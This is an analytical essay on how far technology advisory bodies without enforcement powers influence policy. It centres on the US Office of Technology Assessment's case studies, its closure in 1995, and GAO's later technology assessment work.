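# Do advisory bodies without enforcement powers change technology policy?

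## What these bodies are and how their influence can be measured

An advisory body is an organisation that gives decision-makers information, options or recommendations which they are free to reject. Governments and parliaments have set up many such bodies to study where technology is heading, because ministers and legislators must decide laws and budgets on subjects few of them know well. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which served Congress from 1972 to 1995, was the first attached to a legislature, and several European parliaments created their own from the 1980s. The newest are the British and American government institutes that test advanced AI models, mostly without legal powers.

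An advisory body has no enforcement powers, meaning legal authority to compel others to act, for example by order, licence, fine or ban. A nuclear regulator can shut down a reactor, whereas an advisory office can publish a finding that the reactor is unsafe, which the minister who receives it can ignore. Regulators are not necessarily the better source of knowledge, however. In *Shaping the impact*, a comparison of eight European parliamentary offices, Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez (2003) noted that regulators' technical work is sure to have an effect, but that its quality and independence have varied greatly.

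### Horizon scanning, foresight and technology assessment

Advisory bodies on technology do three main kinds of study. One is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. For example, POST's *Horizon Scan 2024* (2024), from the science office of the UK Parliament, covers emerging policy issues for the following five years. The Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, which British civil servants use, describes how these signs start as background noise and may form a pattern once someone connects them with other information.

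Foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to inform decisions made now. A common method is to take two large uncertainties, each with two possible outcomes, and combine them into four scenarios. The example in the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) uses whether the UK leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed. Officials then check how a proposed policy would fare in each scenario. According to the guide, forecasting models project past trends forward on a fixed view of how the system works, while foresight allows for the system itself to change.

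Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects, good and bad, and of the policy options it raises. The U.S. Congress's *Technology Assessment Act of 1972* founded the Office of Technology Assessment and required it to provide "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology.

For delivery drones, a horizon scan might find a rise in patents and a few unusual local trials. A foresight exercise might test a city's transport plan against two possible futures, one with heavy drone traffic and one in which the public had turned against drones. An assessment would start from the drones themselves, examine noise, privacy, accidents and jobs, and set out what a legislature could do about each.

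In practice, technology assessment, foresight and horizon scanning overlap, so an office's name is a poor guide to its work. British official usage treats horizon scanning as one of the tools of foresight. Nielsen and Klüver (2016), in *On the Concept of Cross-European Technology Assessment*, trace technology assessment to 1960s academics worried about chemical and nuclear risks, and find that in Europe it has since converged with foresight and with methods for consulting citizens.

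### What "without enforcement powers" covers

Bodies that cannot order anyone to act differ a good deal in what the law gives them, and some have no formal powers. None of the eight European offices that Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez compared had anything like a veto, or even a guaranteed role in informing particular legislation before parliament passed it.

A stronger power is the right to information. Under the 1972 Act, American federal agencies had to give the Office of Technology Assessment information, statistics and technical assistance on request. The Act also let the office's governing board, made up of members of both houses of Congress, issue subpoenas, which are legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents. The office never used this power. Its former assistant director Peter Blair, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, thought board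 members would probably have seen using it as an overreach. Many of them chaired standing committees with their own subpoena powers. When an agency withheld something, staff could ask those members for help, and Blair recalled that the office usually prevailed. An advisory body may therefore be able to put considerable pressure on agencies through the legislators on its board, without using its formal powers. But a subpoena can compel only evidence, so it could not have made Congress adopt any option from the office's reports.

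A duty to respond requires the recipient of advice, by law or custom, to answer it publicly. British governments have this duty toward some of their standing advisers. They can reject the advice, but must do so in public and usually with reasons. The 1972 Act put no such duty on Congress.

### Three ways of using advice

Influence means different things depending on what the recipient does with the advice. The usual starting point is the work of Carol Weiss, an American scholar who spent decades studying how officials use research. Weiss (1979), in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, distinguished seven senses of "use". Three are enough for most purposes:

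- Direct use is advice that changes a specific decision, law or budget. Weiss's term was "instrumental".
- Conceptual use is advice that changes how people understand a problem, often years before any decision.
- Strategic use is advice cited to support a position that its user already held. Weiss also called this "tactical".

Her later lists add imposed use, a form of direct use in which a rule requires officials to apply research, for instance by tying budgets to programmes backed by evidence.

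Most people who ask whether advice works have direct use in mind, which is rare. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review of this literature, gives the example of the census, whose count is entered into a formula that allots seats in Congress, but treats such cases as exceptions. It cites an estimate that programmes chosen on evidence of effectiveness received about $1.2 billion of $670 billion in US non-military discretionary spending in 2011, or less than 0.2%. Patashnik (2019), in *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, reports that empirical studies have uniformly found that policy reports have little independent effect on legislators' decisions in Congress. Patashnik adds that such verdicts hold Congress to an unrealistic standard. That criticism seems fair, because a legislature has to bargain among interests even when it has policy reports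 to draw on.

Weiss thought that conceptual use was probably the most common kind. In 1977 she wrote that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". In *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake*, Conaway contrasts this with the habit in education of picturing a policymaker who reads a report and then decides. Weiss thought this gradual spread of ideas could also be harmful, which she called "endarkenment", because ideas lose their qualifications as they spread and some were wrong to begin with.

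Weiss's later interviews with congressional committee staff complicate this picture. *Congressional committees as users of analysis* (Weiss, 1989) found that staff used analysis mainly for political advantage, though they also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. Weiss saw little sign that it changed how they conceived a problem. Congress may be a different kind of client from an executive agency. Interviews may also be bad at catching conceptual use, since people whose views have shifted over five years may not remember what shifted them. The National Research Council makes a related criticism of the whole scheme, that nobody can observe what users are thinking and that users themselves probably cannot draw these lines sharply.

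Strategic use is unpopular among scientists, who resent seeing their work used to support a conclusion someone had already reached. The National Research Council defends it up to a point. A politician who argues from evidence makes it harder for opponents to ignore that evidence, and over time more of the debate is about it. But a citation in a speech is weak proof that a report influenced a decision, since the speaker might have voted the same way without it.

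### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Research on environmental and agricultural policy offers an influential explanation of why some advice gets used while other, equally sound advice does not. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied water management in the United States, international crop research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They argued that the intended users of information must see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Information is credible if users find it scientifically sound, salient if it is relevant to their choices and arrives at the right time, and legitimate if they regard the process behind it as fair and open to their concerns. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), the team's best-known statement of this claim, argues that efforts to apply science are more likely to succeed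 when they raise all three at once.

Two examples in the 2002 paper show how a single weakness can undermine good work. The Global Biodiversity Assessment was a large scientific exercise for the countries that had signed the biodiversity convention, but they had little interest in the questions the assessors chose and largely ignored the result. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first focused on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting of participants, but developing countries then complained that the process lacked their scientists and perspectives.

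Strengthening one attribute can also weaken another. An office that lets politicians help frame its questions will probably produce more relevant answers, but those politicians' rivals may then suspect that politics influenced the science and find it less credible. Cash and colleagues think each attribute has a minimum level that varies by issue and over time, but they do not say what it is.

That makes the theory easy to abuse, because when a government ignores a report, one can always say afterwards that the report must have failed one of the criteria. The criteria are most useful when an observer can judge them before the outcome is known, from facts such as who sat on the panel, who asked for the study, and whether it came out before the vote.

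### The attribution problem

Attribution, or working out how much of a decision was due to the advice, is the hardest part of judging any advisory body. The theory just described helps to explain why. Relevant advice deals with problems already on the decision-maker's agenda, and they are there because ministers, lobbyists or voters are already pushing for action. The better timed a report is, the more likely it is that opinion was shifting before anyone wrote it.

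Much of the evidence also comes from interested parties. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez gathered theirs through questionnaires and interviews with the people who ran the offices. Their main result is more believable because it is unflattering to those people. The offices had the most effect on what parliaments knew and the least on action such as new laws or policies. Strong political effects were "few and far between". The clearest case was a Danish Board of Technology report on food and genes, which set off a debate that led to legislation on genetically modified food, but the Danish interviewees said it was very difficult to isolate the report as the cause.

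Some effects of advice leave no evidence. *The Futures Toolkit* lists "bad ideas avoided" among the benefits of foresight but says that proving the link afterwards "will be hard". It sensibly advises involving decision-makers from the start, but a minister who helped shape a study may later remember its conclusions as her own, which hides the study's influence. An office that sets out five options without recommending any can nearly always point to one that resembles the eventual law, whether or not its work had any effect.

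A hypothetical case shows what better evidence would look like. A parliament's technology office publishes a report recommending that owners register every delivery drone heavier than 900 grams. Two years later, the parliament passes a law with exactly that requirement, and the office counts the law as a success.

An advisory report's influence can be traced through drafting history, the testimony of decision-makers, and comparison with a place that lacked the advice. The ministry's files show that officials had written a drone registration bill four months before the report came out, after a drone fell into a crowd at a football ground. Their draft set the limit at 2 kilograms. The 900-gram figure first appears six weeks after the report, with a margin note citing the report. The official who drafted the bill says she took the figure from the report. A committee member who fought the lower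 limit says the same, and his testimony is stronger evidence because he has no reason to flatter the technology office that issued the report. A neighbouring country with similar drone traffic but no technology office passed a registration law in the same year, with a limit of 2 kilograms.

This evidence suggests that registration would have been introduced without the report, but that the report lowered the threshold. The office can claim credit for the 1,100-gram reduction. If the ministry's first draft had already set the threshold at 900 grams, the office could have claimed very little credit, even though outsiders would have seen the same sequence of report and law.

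Real cases are seldom this clear, because drafting files stay closed for years and people embellish their recollections as they retell them. Comparisons between countries are also unreliable, because legislators borrow from abroad. European technology offices were created partly because politicians had looked at the American one, and a country with no office may still use another country's reports. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez also point out that most studies look only at countries where such offices took root, which leaves few cases without advice for comparison.

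### Features of design

Six features of a body's design affect whether anyone uses its advice. The first is the client, meaning the committee, minister or agency for whom the advice is written. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez distinguish offices that work chiefly for parliament from those, like the Danish and Dutch ones, that also have a mission to encourage public debate. The first kind has easier access to members, who tend to regard its reports as their own and therefore trust them, while the second has more room to find allies outside parliament. Closer ties to members did not seem to produce more legislation in European parliaments, where a disciplined majority usually backs the government.

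Agenda control is the power to decide which subjects the body studies. Under the 1972 Act, a committee chair, the board, or the director after consulting the board could request an assessment. Clients who choose the topics get answers to questions they care about, but they can also keep awkward subjects from being studied.

A body's access to information depends on whether it can produce its own evidence, as well as on the legal rights described above. Congress barred the Office of Technology Assessment from running laboratories or test facilities, so it had to rely on other people's measurements. The AI institutes can get first-hand results through pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests an AI model before the developer releases it. Without legal powers, however, they need the developer to give them access.

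The duty to respond and the rules on publication both affect how easily a government can ignore advice. Opposition parties and journalists can take up a public report even when the client would rather they did not. Confidential advice may be franker and easier for a minister to accept, but outsiders have almost no way to trace its effect. The 1972 Act allowed the office to publish, subject to security law and the board's right to withhold material on certain grounds.

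Finally, an advisory body's funding may not be secure. Congress authorised up to $5 million for the American office's first two fiscal years but set no amount for later years, so the office's survival depended on each new round of appropriations. In Germany, the state government of Baden-Württemberg decided in 2003 to stop funding its technology assessment centre. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez conclude from such cases that an office that presses hard for a policy risks its budget when the majority changes. They also conclude that some of the habits that best help an office survive, such as loyalty to its client and a low profile, reduce its chances of changing policy.

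## The US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

In the early 1960s Congress voted on fast-growing science budgets with little expert advice of its own. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often relied on "the very scientists who have conceived the program" and who would spend the money if Congress approved it. His bill for a congressional science office never reached the floor. Such complaints grew over the next decade, as Congress fought presidents over missile defence and a supersonic airliner. In 1972 the Republican Charles Mosher told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Both speeches appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by Congress's research staff.

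Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House science subcommittee, hoped for early warning of the harm that new technologies might do, above all to the environment. His subcommittee introduced the term "technology assessment" in 1966. Industry leaders suspected that it meant regulation and called it "technology harassment". The economist Larry Ruff testified that societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, and that Congress would do better to charge polluters a fee. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, shows that Daddario and his allies responded by talking less about managing technology and more about information for Congress. This helped to pass the bill, but it also meant that most members were voting for a source of facts to use against the executive branch and had little interest in early warning.

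The original bill to create the office put four presidential appointees on its governing board. In the House debate, Jack Brooks of Texas calculated that the president would effectively control seven of the board's eleven seats. The House switched to a board made up entirely of representatives and senators, then passed the bill by 256 votes to 118. Democrats backed it by 180 to 39, while Republicans split 76 to 79. One Republican opponent, H.R. Gross, asked why the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, could not simply hire a few more people. Republicans made much the same argument when they closed the office in 1995.

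### How the office worked

Under the final law, six senators and six representatives sat on the board, with each group split evenly between the parties. The chair alternated between the two houses every two years. The board appointed the director and had to approve each study before work began. Most requests for studies came from committee chairs, and ordinary members could not request one. According to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a history of the office, staff also insisted that the committee's senior minority member agree to the request, so that no study began as one party's project.

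Small staff teams wrote most of the reports. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 from 1985, but the office drew on perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. Each full assessment had an advisory panel that included people with opposing interests in the subject, and drafts went through several rounds of external review. A project typically cost about half a million dollars.

The reports set out options and their likely consequences instead of telling Congress what to do. Peter Blair, the former assistant director, told Statecraft that only the very first assessment made recommendations and that the office soon saw this as a mistake. Options let both parties use the same report, but they annoyed some clients. One leading congressman complained to the New York Times that Congress needed "clear strategic advice". The office's board had subpoena power, which it never used, but even that power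 could not make Congress act on a report.

The Act also created an advisory council made up of ten outsiders and the heads of two other congressional agencies. Supporters of Daddario's original idea hoped the council would help choose the subjects of studies, but the board sidelined it almost at once. Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's first chairman, wanted a study of generic drugs to settle a dispute before his own health subcommittee, and the board approved it without waiting a month for the council to meet. The council's chairman, Harold Brown, resigned in 1975.

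### Russell Peterson's long-range agenda

In the early years several board members placed their own aides on the office's staff. This caused a crisis in 1977, when Daddario, the first director, resigned amid reports that Kennedy wanted a long-time aide in the job. Both men denied it, but a Republican quit the board, saying that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation". The next director, Russell Peterson, was a chemist and former Republican governor of Delaware. By Peterson's account, he took hiring away from the board despite one senator's threat to halve the budget if he did, and the threat came to nothing.

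Peterson then tried to change how the office chose its subjects. The staff used advice from more than 5,000 outsiders to draw up a priority list that included water supply, food supply, disease prevention and population growth. These were the large, forward-looking inquiries that Daddario had wanted in the 1960s.

The board resisted Peterson's list. Many of its members chaired committees, and the budget was fixed, so every study on the list left less money for the ones they wanted. Blair remembers this as the main objection and thinks Peterson overreached. Peterson recalled a more personal fight with Senator Orrin Hatch, who disliked the proposed population study because it discussed contraception and later accused Peterson of ethical lapses and waste. Both accounts may well be right. Peterson left in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

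John Gibbons, a physicist who ran the office for the next 14 years, started an annual survey of what committees needed. The office's reputation recovered. It still did some forward-looking work, usually when staff could interest a committee in a subject before it became urgent, but the committees kept control of the agenda.

### The polygraph study

In its parting account, *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, the office counted "the many items of legislation it influenced" as part of its legacy. The example its admirers cite most often is a 1983 study of the polygraph, or lie detector.

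In February 1983, Jack Brooks, chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, and Frank Horton, its senior Republican, asked the office to study polygraph testing. By the time the office published *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) in November, the Reagan administration had authorised agencies to make employees take polygraph tests in leak investigations. It had also announced that agencies could use the tests to screen staff with access to highly classified information.

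The office reviewed existing research and did no experiments of its own. In the study's final chapter, *Conclusions*, it separated the polygraph's use in criminal investigations from its use in screening employees, which earlier reviews had treated together. Ten field studies of criminal investigations, where police already have a few suspects, met the office's minimum standards. On average, examiners in these studies correctly identified 86 percent of guilty people and 76 percent of innocent people. They judged 10 percent of the guilty to be truthful and 19 percent of the innocent to be lying. These results are better than chance, but the error rate is serious. The office found almost no relevant research on screening employees.

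It also explained why screening would work badly even with a much better test. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 employees, one of whom has leaked secrets, with a test that is right 95 percent of the time. The test will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about 50 innocent people, so an employee who fails has only about a 2 percent chance of being guilty. Even a test that is right 99 percent of the time would produce about ten false alarms for every leaker caught.

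Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which barred most private employers from using lie detectors. The votes were 69 to 27 in the Senate and 254 to 158 in the House, according to a CIA memorandum, *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988). Cross (1989), in *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, reported that the law eliminated 85 percent of all tests. The New Atlantis describes the Act as resting "in no small part" on the office's findings.

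The link between the study and the Act is weaker than this suggests. The Office of Technology Assessment had studied the testing of federal employees, but the Act covers only commercial businesses, not government agencies, according to the American Polygraph Association's guide to the Act. According to a U.S. House of Representatives report, the committee that asked for the study had already found the polygraph scientifically unsupported in 1965 and again in 1976, and Brooks had moved against the Defense Department's proposed testing rules in July 1983, four months before the study came out. Concern for employees' rights also motivated the Act, and the office had left privacy and ethics out of its study, as the committee had asked.

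Still, the argument about false alarms applies to shops screening cashiers as much as to agencies screening analysts, and a Senate sponsor of the ban quoted the office's finding on screening. The study probably gave opponents of the polygraph a stronger and more neutral authority than they had before. Brooks's committee used it strategically. It may have changed some other members' minds, but no drafting record or testimony shows that it did.

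### Electricity and the Social Security computers

By the 1980s, American nuclear plants had run far over budget and there were too few transmission lines. A few utilities wanted more competition, but most warned that it would make the electricity system fail. The office studied whether the grid could still function under deregulation and concluded that competition was technically workable if Congress introduced it carefully. Congress later opened wholesale power generation to more competitors in the Energy Policy Act of 1992.

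Blair, who ran the energy programme, says that John Dingell, chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, was especially grateful because the utilities had been "screaming at him". This is plausible, because a committee chairman could use a technical answer to a technical objection, and it would have weakened the utilities' best argument. But Blair is describing the success of his own programme and does not connect the study to any particular clause of a law. The cost overruns and the utilities that wanted competition were also pushing Congress in the same direction.

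The office also gave Congress another kind of help, which is easier to believe in because it was routine. When Congress was debating the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, committee staff from both parties asked the office's analysts to work out how particular provisions would affect particular states. Blair recalls a senator describing the analysts as shared staff. Such work could shape a bill but leave little trace in published reports.

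The Social Security case involves the most money. The Social Security Administration planned to replace its mainframes with more than $1 billion of new computers and network equipment over five years. The General Accounting Office had already found problems with the plan when Congress asked for a second opinion. In 1994 the Office of Technology Assessment judged the upgrade sound, but said the Social Security Administration had not thought enough about how the equipment would improve its service to the public. According to The New Atlantis, Congress then used the options the office had laid out to save several hundred million dollars.

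If that is right, one report saved more than a decade's worth of the office's budget, which peaked at $21.3 million a year. But The New Atlantis does not explain which purchases Congress cut or delayed, and the office had not advised against the upgrade as a whole. The auditors who raised the alarm first also deserve some of the credit. This is probably direct use, but the size of the saving is uncertain.

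### The missile defence reports

In March 1983, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. The office's first response, in April 1984, was a background paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became Secretary of Defense. Carter examined whether lasers and other beam weapons in space could stop a missile attack, and found the chance "so remote that it should not serve as the basis" of national policy. A full assessment in 1985 was more balanced but offered supporters little hope. In a third report in 1988, whose classified version ran to about 900 pages, the office concluded that at best the system might destroy "a modest fraction" of the incoming missiles.

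The Pentagon and the White House attacked the first paper, and the administration accused the office of exposing defence secrets. Kunkle found this accusation unfounded. In a 1984 paper, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the office's quality controls in general but argued that at least one division had put discrediting the programme ahead of objective analysis. Gibbons had three analysts review Carter's paper. They commended it and advised against withdrawing it, but Heritage replied that the reviewers were themselves unsympathetic to missile defence.

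Blair, who was there, says the dispute was technical and the paper addressed only whether the system would work. That may be true, but for the 1984 paper the office skipped the advisory panel and the consultation with interested parties that normally protected it. It published one contractor's judgement on a highly partisan technical question. Even if Carter's physics was right, Republicans had reason to find the process unfair, which is the failure of legitimacy that Cash and colleagues describe.

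Democrats used the 1988 report to argue for scaling back the programme. This use was mostly strategic, since many of them already opposed the programme. The reports may have had their clearest effect on the office itself, because many Republicans still resented them when the party took control of Congress in 1995.

### How committees used the reports

The four cases are ones people remember, so they are a poor guide to what usually happened to a report. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Senate appropriations chairman, passed on colleagues' complaints that most of the studies ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". The office's defenders reply that some of its best work led Congress to drop bad bills, so no law shows its effect.

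Several scholars have studied the use of policy reports more systematically. Patashnik cites David Whiteman's 1995 work on Congress, along with one other source, for the conclusion that such reports have little independent effect there.

In Weiss's 1989 interviews, committee staff reported using analysis mainly for political advantage. They valued information more when they knew its source and understood the source's political motives, which helps to explain why the office spent so much effort on its bipartisan board and on briefings. Weiss also suggested that new ways of seeing a problem might form outside Congress and reach it through informal channels. If so, interviews with committee staff would miss much of the influence of a public report that academics, journalists and agencies had read first.

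The broadest evidence comes from *Expertise for emerging technology* (Lewallen, 2023), which analysed all the reports that the office published from 1974 to 1995. Nearly every committee requested at least one, but a few committees in each house requested most of them, and these tended to have lower prestige among members. Requests were not directly related to the committees' immediate legislative efforts. Lewallen argues that a report had symbolic value because it signalled that a committee's leaders were important enough for experts to keep informed.

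That is some evidence against the view that committees asked for studies because they had bills to write. The reports may still have been used for a later bill or by a different committee. One exception to the pattern was Dingell's Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the most powerful in the House, which was among the office's most frequent clients from 1985.

### The office's review of its own work

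In 1992 Gibbons had five staff members examine the quality of the office's policy analysis. Their internal report, *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993), covered 18 assessments that programme managers had picked as good examples, so its criticisms apply to some of the office's better work. The reviewers also consulted congressional staff and outside experts, nearly all of whom thought very highly of the office. They chose not to examine whether the assessments had any impact.

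The 18 reports took 26 months on average, although poor records make the figure rough. A Congress lasts two years, so a committee could easily ask for a study before an election and receive it after its membership had changed. Committees were partly to blame for the delay because they often asked too late. Two reports led by experienced directors who already knew something of the subject were faster. One on exploring the Moon and Mars took about six months, and one on car fuel economy took 15. The reviewers also found that some late reports had contributed to laws passed up to five years later.

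The reviewers found major or minor lapses in objectivity in seven of the 18 reports by one count, and in a third of them by another count in the same document. One report was so one-sided that it looked like advocacy. Former congressional aides separately judged ten of the same reports. Each group found lapses in five of the ten, but only two reports were on both lists. Two groups picking five reports each at random would usually overlap on two or three, so informed readers apparently had no common standard of objectivity.

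The reviewers heard no complaint that the office consistently favoured one party, but a workshop participant objected that it usually proposed more federal action. Only three of the 18 reports included an option for a smaller federal role. A body that advises the federal legislature will naturally write about federal action, but a list of options that are nearly all new federal programmes does not look neutral to a conservative reader.

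Seven of the reports contained explicit or implicit recommendations, although the office believed it made none. Many staff wrongly thought the 1972 Act forbade them. The reviewers considered three of the seven well supported by evidence and the other four questionable.

Eight reports had little or no analysis of their options, such as what each would cost or whether it would work. Only nine compared options with one another. When the reviewers asked how teams had developed their options, the most common answers were brainstorming and the project director "sitting and thinking". This was a serious weakness because the office offered options in place of recommendations. Congressional staff disagreed about whether they wanted options, but almost all agreed that any the office presented needed analysis. Without it, a list of options gives legislators little help in choosing and makes it easy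 for them to pick whichever one suits a position they already hold.

### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994, for the first time in four decades, after promising to cut Congress's own spending. Within weeks Senate Republicans proposed abolishing the office, and it closed on 29 September 1995. Whiteman (1997) wrote in *Congress and Policy Analysis* that the decision reinforced Congress's reputation for not particularly valuing policy analysis. But Congress kept its three other analytical agencies, so a general dislike of analysis cannot fully explain the closure.

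Republican leaders closed the office partly for symbolic reasons. It cost about 1 percent of the legislative budget, but closing it let the new majority say that it had eliminated an entire agency. The General Accounting Office survived, although it lost several times as many staff as the Office of Technology Assessment had ever employed. Defenders of the closed office replied that the saving was trivial beside the cost of one bad decision on technology, and a Democratic senator compared the closure to starting a diet by removing one's brain. Much of the press agreed. Symbolism explains why Republican leaders wanted to close an agency, but not why they chose this one.

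Some Republicans thought the office was biased. The quarrels over Kennedy and missile defence had left a lasting impression, and Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, called the office a bureaucracy "made up largely of liberal Democrats". The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans privately considered it too liberal to keep funding, though they rarely said so in public. The office's defenders pointed to its evenly split board and to the Republicans who tried to save it, including Amo Houghton and Henry Hyde. Blair doubts that the missile defence reports were the main cause of the closure. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the timing partly supports him, because the office survived for seven years after the last of those reports. Its survival is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because Democrats controlled the House during those years.

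The main public argument for closing the office was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who managed the spending bill in the House, praised its staff but said that the General Accounting Office and the Congressional Research Service could do its job. Defenders replied that auditors mostly look back at existing programmes and that the research service works too fast for long studies. A research service employee who had also spent time at the Office of Technology Assessment told The New Atlantis that anything taking two weeks at the service "used to be called a 'major project'". The Senate Appropriations Committee said that merging the two agencies would substantially harm the research service.

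On this point, the defenders described the office's work more accurately, but Kunkle identifies a problem they could not easily solve. The office had earned its good reputation by answering committees' questions and avoiding controversy, which made it look more like the Congressional Research Service. If it had stressed the independent, long-range work that set it apart, it would have alarmed a Republican majority that distrusted government direction of industry.

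The complaint that reports came late was better founded. Robert Walker, the new chairman of the House Science Committee, said that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decisions, and the 1993 review largely supports this. Julie Gorte, who had worked at the office, answered that it dealt with "termites in the basement", meaning slow-building problems, and left urgent ones to others. That is a fair defence of studies on subjects that Congress returns to year after year, but not of reports that a committee requested in order to write a particular bill. The National Academies, a body of eminent scientists that Packard suggested as one substitute for the office, often took even longer.

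Finally, the office had few supporters among ordinary members. It worked for committee chairs, and the 1994 election removed the Democrats who held those posts. About a third of members were new to Congress, by Blair's account, and most of them barely knew what the office was. The House did not appoint its six members to the board in 1995, which left the senators to oversee the office alone. Lewallen's finding that requests clustered in less prestigious committees suggests that the office's support was weak even before the election. In the office's defence, Congress had deliberately restricted requests to committees because 143 people could not have produced studies of that size for 535 members.

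This lack of support probably best explains why the office, and not some other agency, became the symbol. The charges of duplication and lateness were old, and Sasser had raised the first in 1979 without doing the office lasting harm. In 1995 too few members had a reason to answer either charge. Houghton proposed moving the work into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million, but the final law provided only the money to close the office. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office just by funding it, as some members have since tried to do.

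## Congress after 1995: audit office assessments and temporary commissions

If the Office of Technology Assessment helped Congress make better decisions, those decisions should have become worse after the office closed. The closure is therefore a rough test of the office's contribution, but too much else changed at the same time for the result to be clear. The new Republican majority had also promised to cut committee staff by a third. Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, describe a longer decline in which Congress moved staff from policy work to communications and constituents' problems. If Congress understood technology less well in 2005 than in 1990, any of these changes could be the reason.

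### Did Congress become worse informed?

The evidence that Congress lacked adequate science advice after 1995 is mostly expert opinion. In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate science advice agency. The National Academy of Public Administration, a non-profit that advises on how to run government, delivered the study in October 2019. It examined six kinds of scientific support and found gaps in four, including short reports and contact with outside experts, but rated most of the gaps as modest. *Science and Technology* (2025), in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes its own technology work, is the source for this summary. A harsher Harvard study from September 2019, quoted by Graves and Schuman, concluded that Congress "has not shown that it has the necessary capacity and expertise" for its constitutional duties.

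Both studies describe Congress 24 years after the closure. To show a decline, they would need a matching measurement from the early 1990s.

Some members think the closure did harm. At a House hearing in December 2019, Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat who had campaigned on restoring the office, said that closing it "probably made us dumber" and more dependent on lobbyists. Bill Foster, a physicist and fellow Democrat, cited a multibillion-dollar missile defence programme that the Pentagon had just cancelled because of technical failures. He thought the office could have warned Congress before it spent the money. Both remarks appear in *OTA Revival Hits A Wall* (2019), an account of the hearing on Casten's website.

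The old office's record weakens Foster's example. The office published three sceptical reports on missile defence in the 1980s, and Congress kept funding the programme. Foster also complained that members now hear a correct scientific point about interceptors as partisan, but much the same happened to those reports.

A stronger test would compare committees that had requested many reports with committees that had requested few, before and after 1995. If the office mattered, the first group's hearings and bills should have changed more after it closed. Congress has never paid to reopen the office, which suggests that most members do not feel the loss, though people rarely notice the lack of a warning they would otherwise have received.

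### Technology assessment at the audit agency

Congress partly replaced the office. In fiscal year 2002 it began directing GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, to do technology assessments. GAO completed 16 between 2002 and 2019, about one a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The old office had published about 750 documents in two decades. That total includes background papers and workshop proceedings, so the two counts are not strictly comparable, but the replacement was clearly much smaller for most of this period.

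GAO's technology assessment work grew quickly after January 2019, when the agency set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team started with 49 people and a plan for 140. By March 2025 GAO projected 175 for that year, more than the Office of Technology Assessment's cap of 143 permanent staff, although the GAO team also audits federal science programmes. From 2019 to early 2025 it published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers. In 2024 it also gave more than 90 quick consultations, some within a day. These shorter products directly address the old complaint that advice came too late. In April 2026 GAO's acting head, Orice Williams Brown, gave senators a list of 44 assessments since 2019, including some still under way. The list, in Brown (2026), *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, covers subjects from fusion energy to the environmental effects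 of generative AI.

GAO's assessments look much like the old office's. A 2023 report on regenerative medicine, which tries to replace damaged tissue and organs, set out 11 policy options and points to weigh for each. The main difference is that GAO often begins assessments on its own initiative, whereas the old office needed its board's approval. This gives GAO's staff more freedom to study subjects early, as Daddario and Peterson had wanted. But GAO addressed its fusion report to four committees and eight individual members who had shown interest, and a report for so many readers may have no chairman who needs it for a bill.

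In a report that Congress requested, GAO states that it has "substantially closed" the gaps found in 2019. This is GAO's judgement of its own work, and it rests largely on counts of products and meetings. The counts show that Congress is getting more advice, but they don't measure what members do with it.

GAO does track its effect on legislation. Brown told the senators that the spending bills for fiscal year 2026 contained more than 30 provisions based on GAO's findings and recommendations. The testimony's examples include Medicaid financing and payments to dead people, and Brown links none of them to a technology assessment. GAO's audits usually recommend a specific action to a specific agency, so the auditors can check later whether it happened. A technology assessment with 11 options gives them nothing as definite to check. GAO's overall record is therefore poor evidence that its technology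 reports change policy.

Funding for technology assessment has not been safe inside a large agency either. GAO has accused the Trump administration of breaking budget laws by withholding money that Congress had approved, and House Republicans have tried to cut GAO's budget, by nearly half in their 2025 bill, according to Roll Call's *Appropriators advance Legislative Branch bill without GAO cuts* (2025). CSRL, in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*, warned that such a cut might eliminate technology assessment, though CSRL had a reason to stress the danger because it wants Congress to reopen the old office. The Senate resisted, and GAO kept its $811.9 million.

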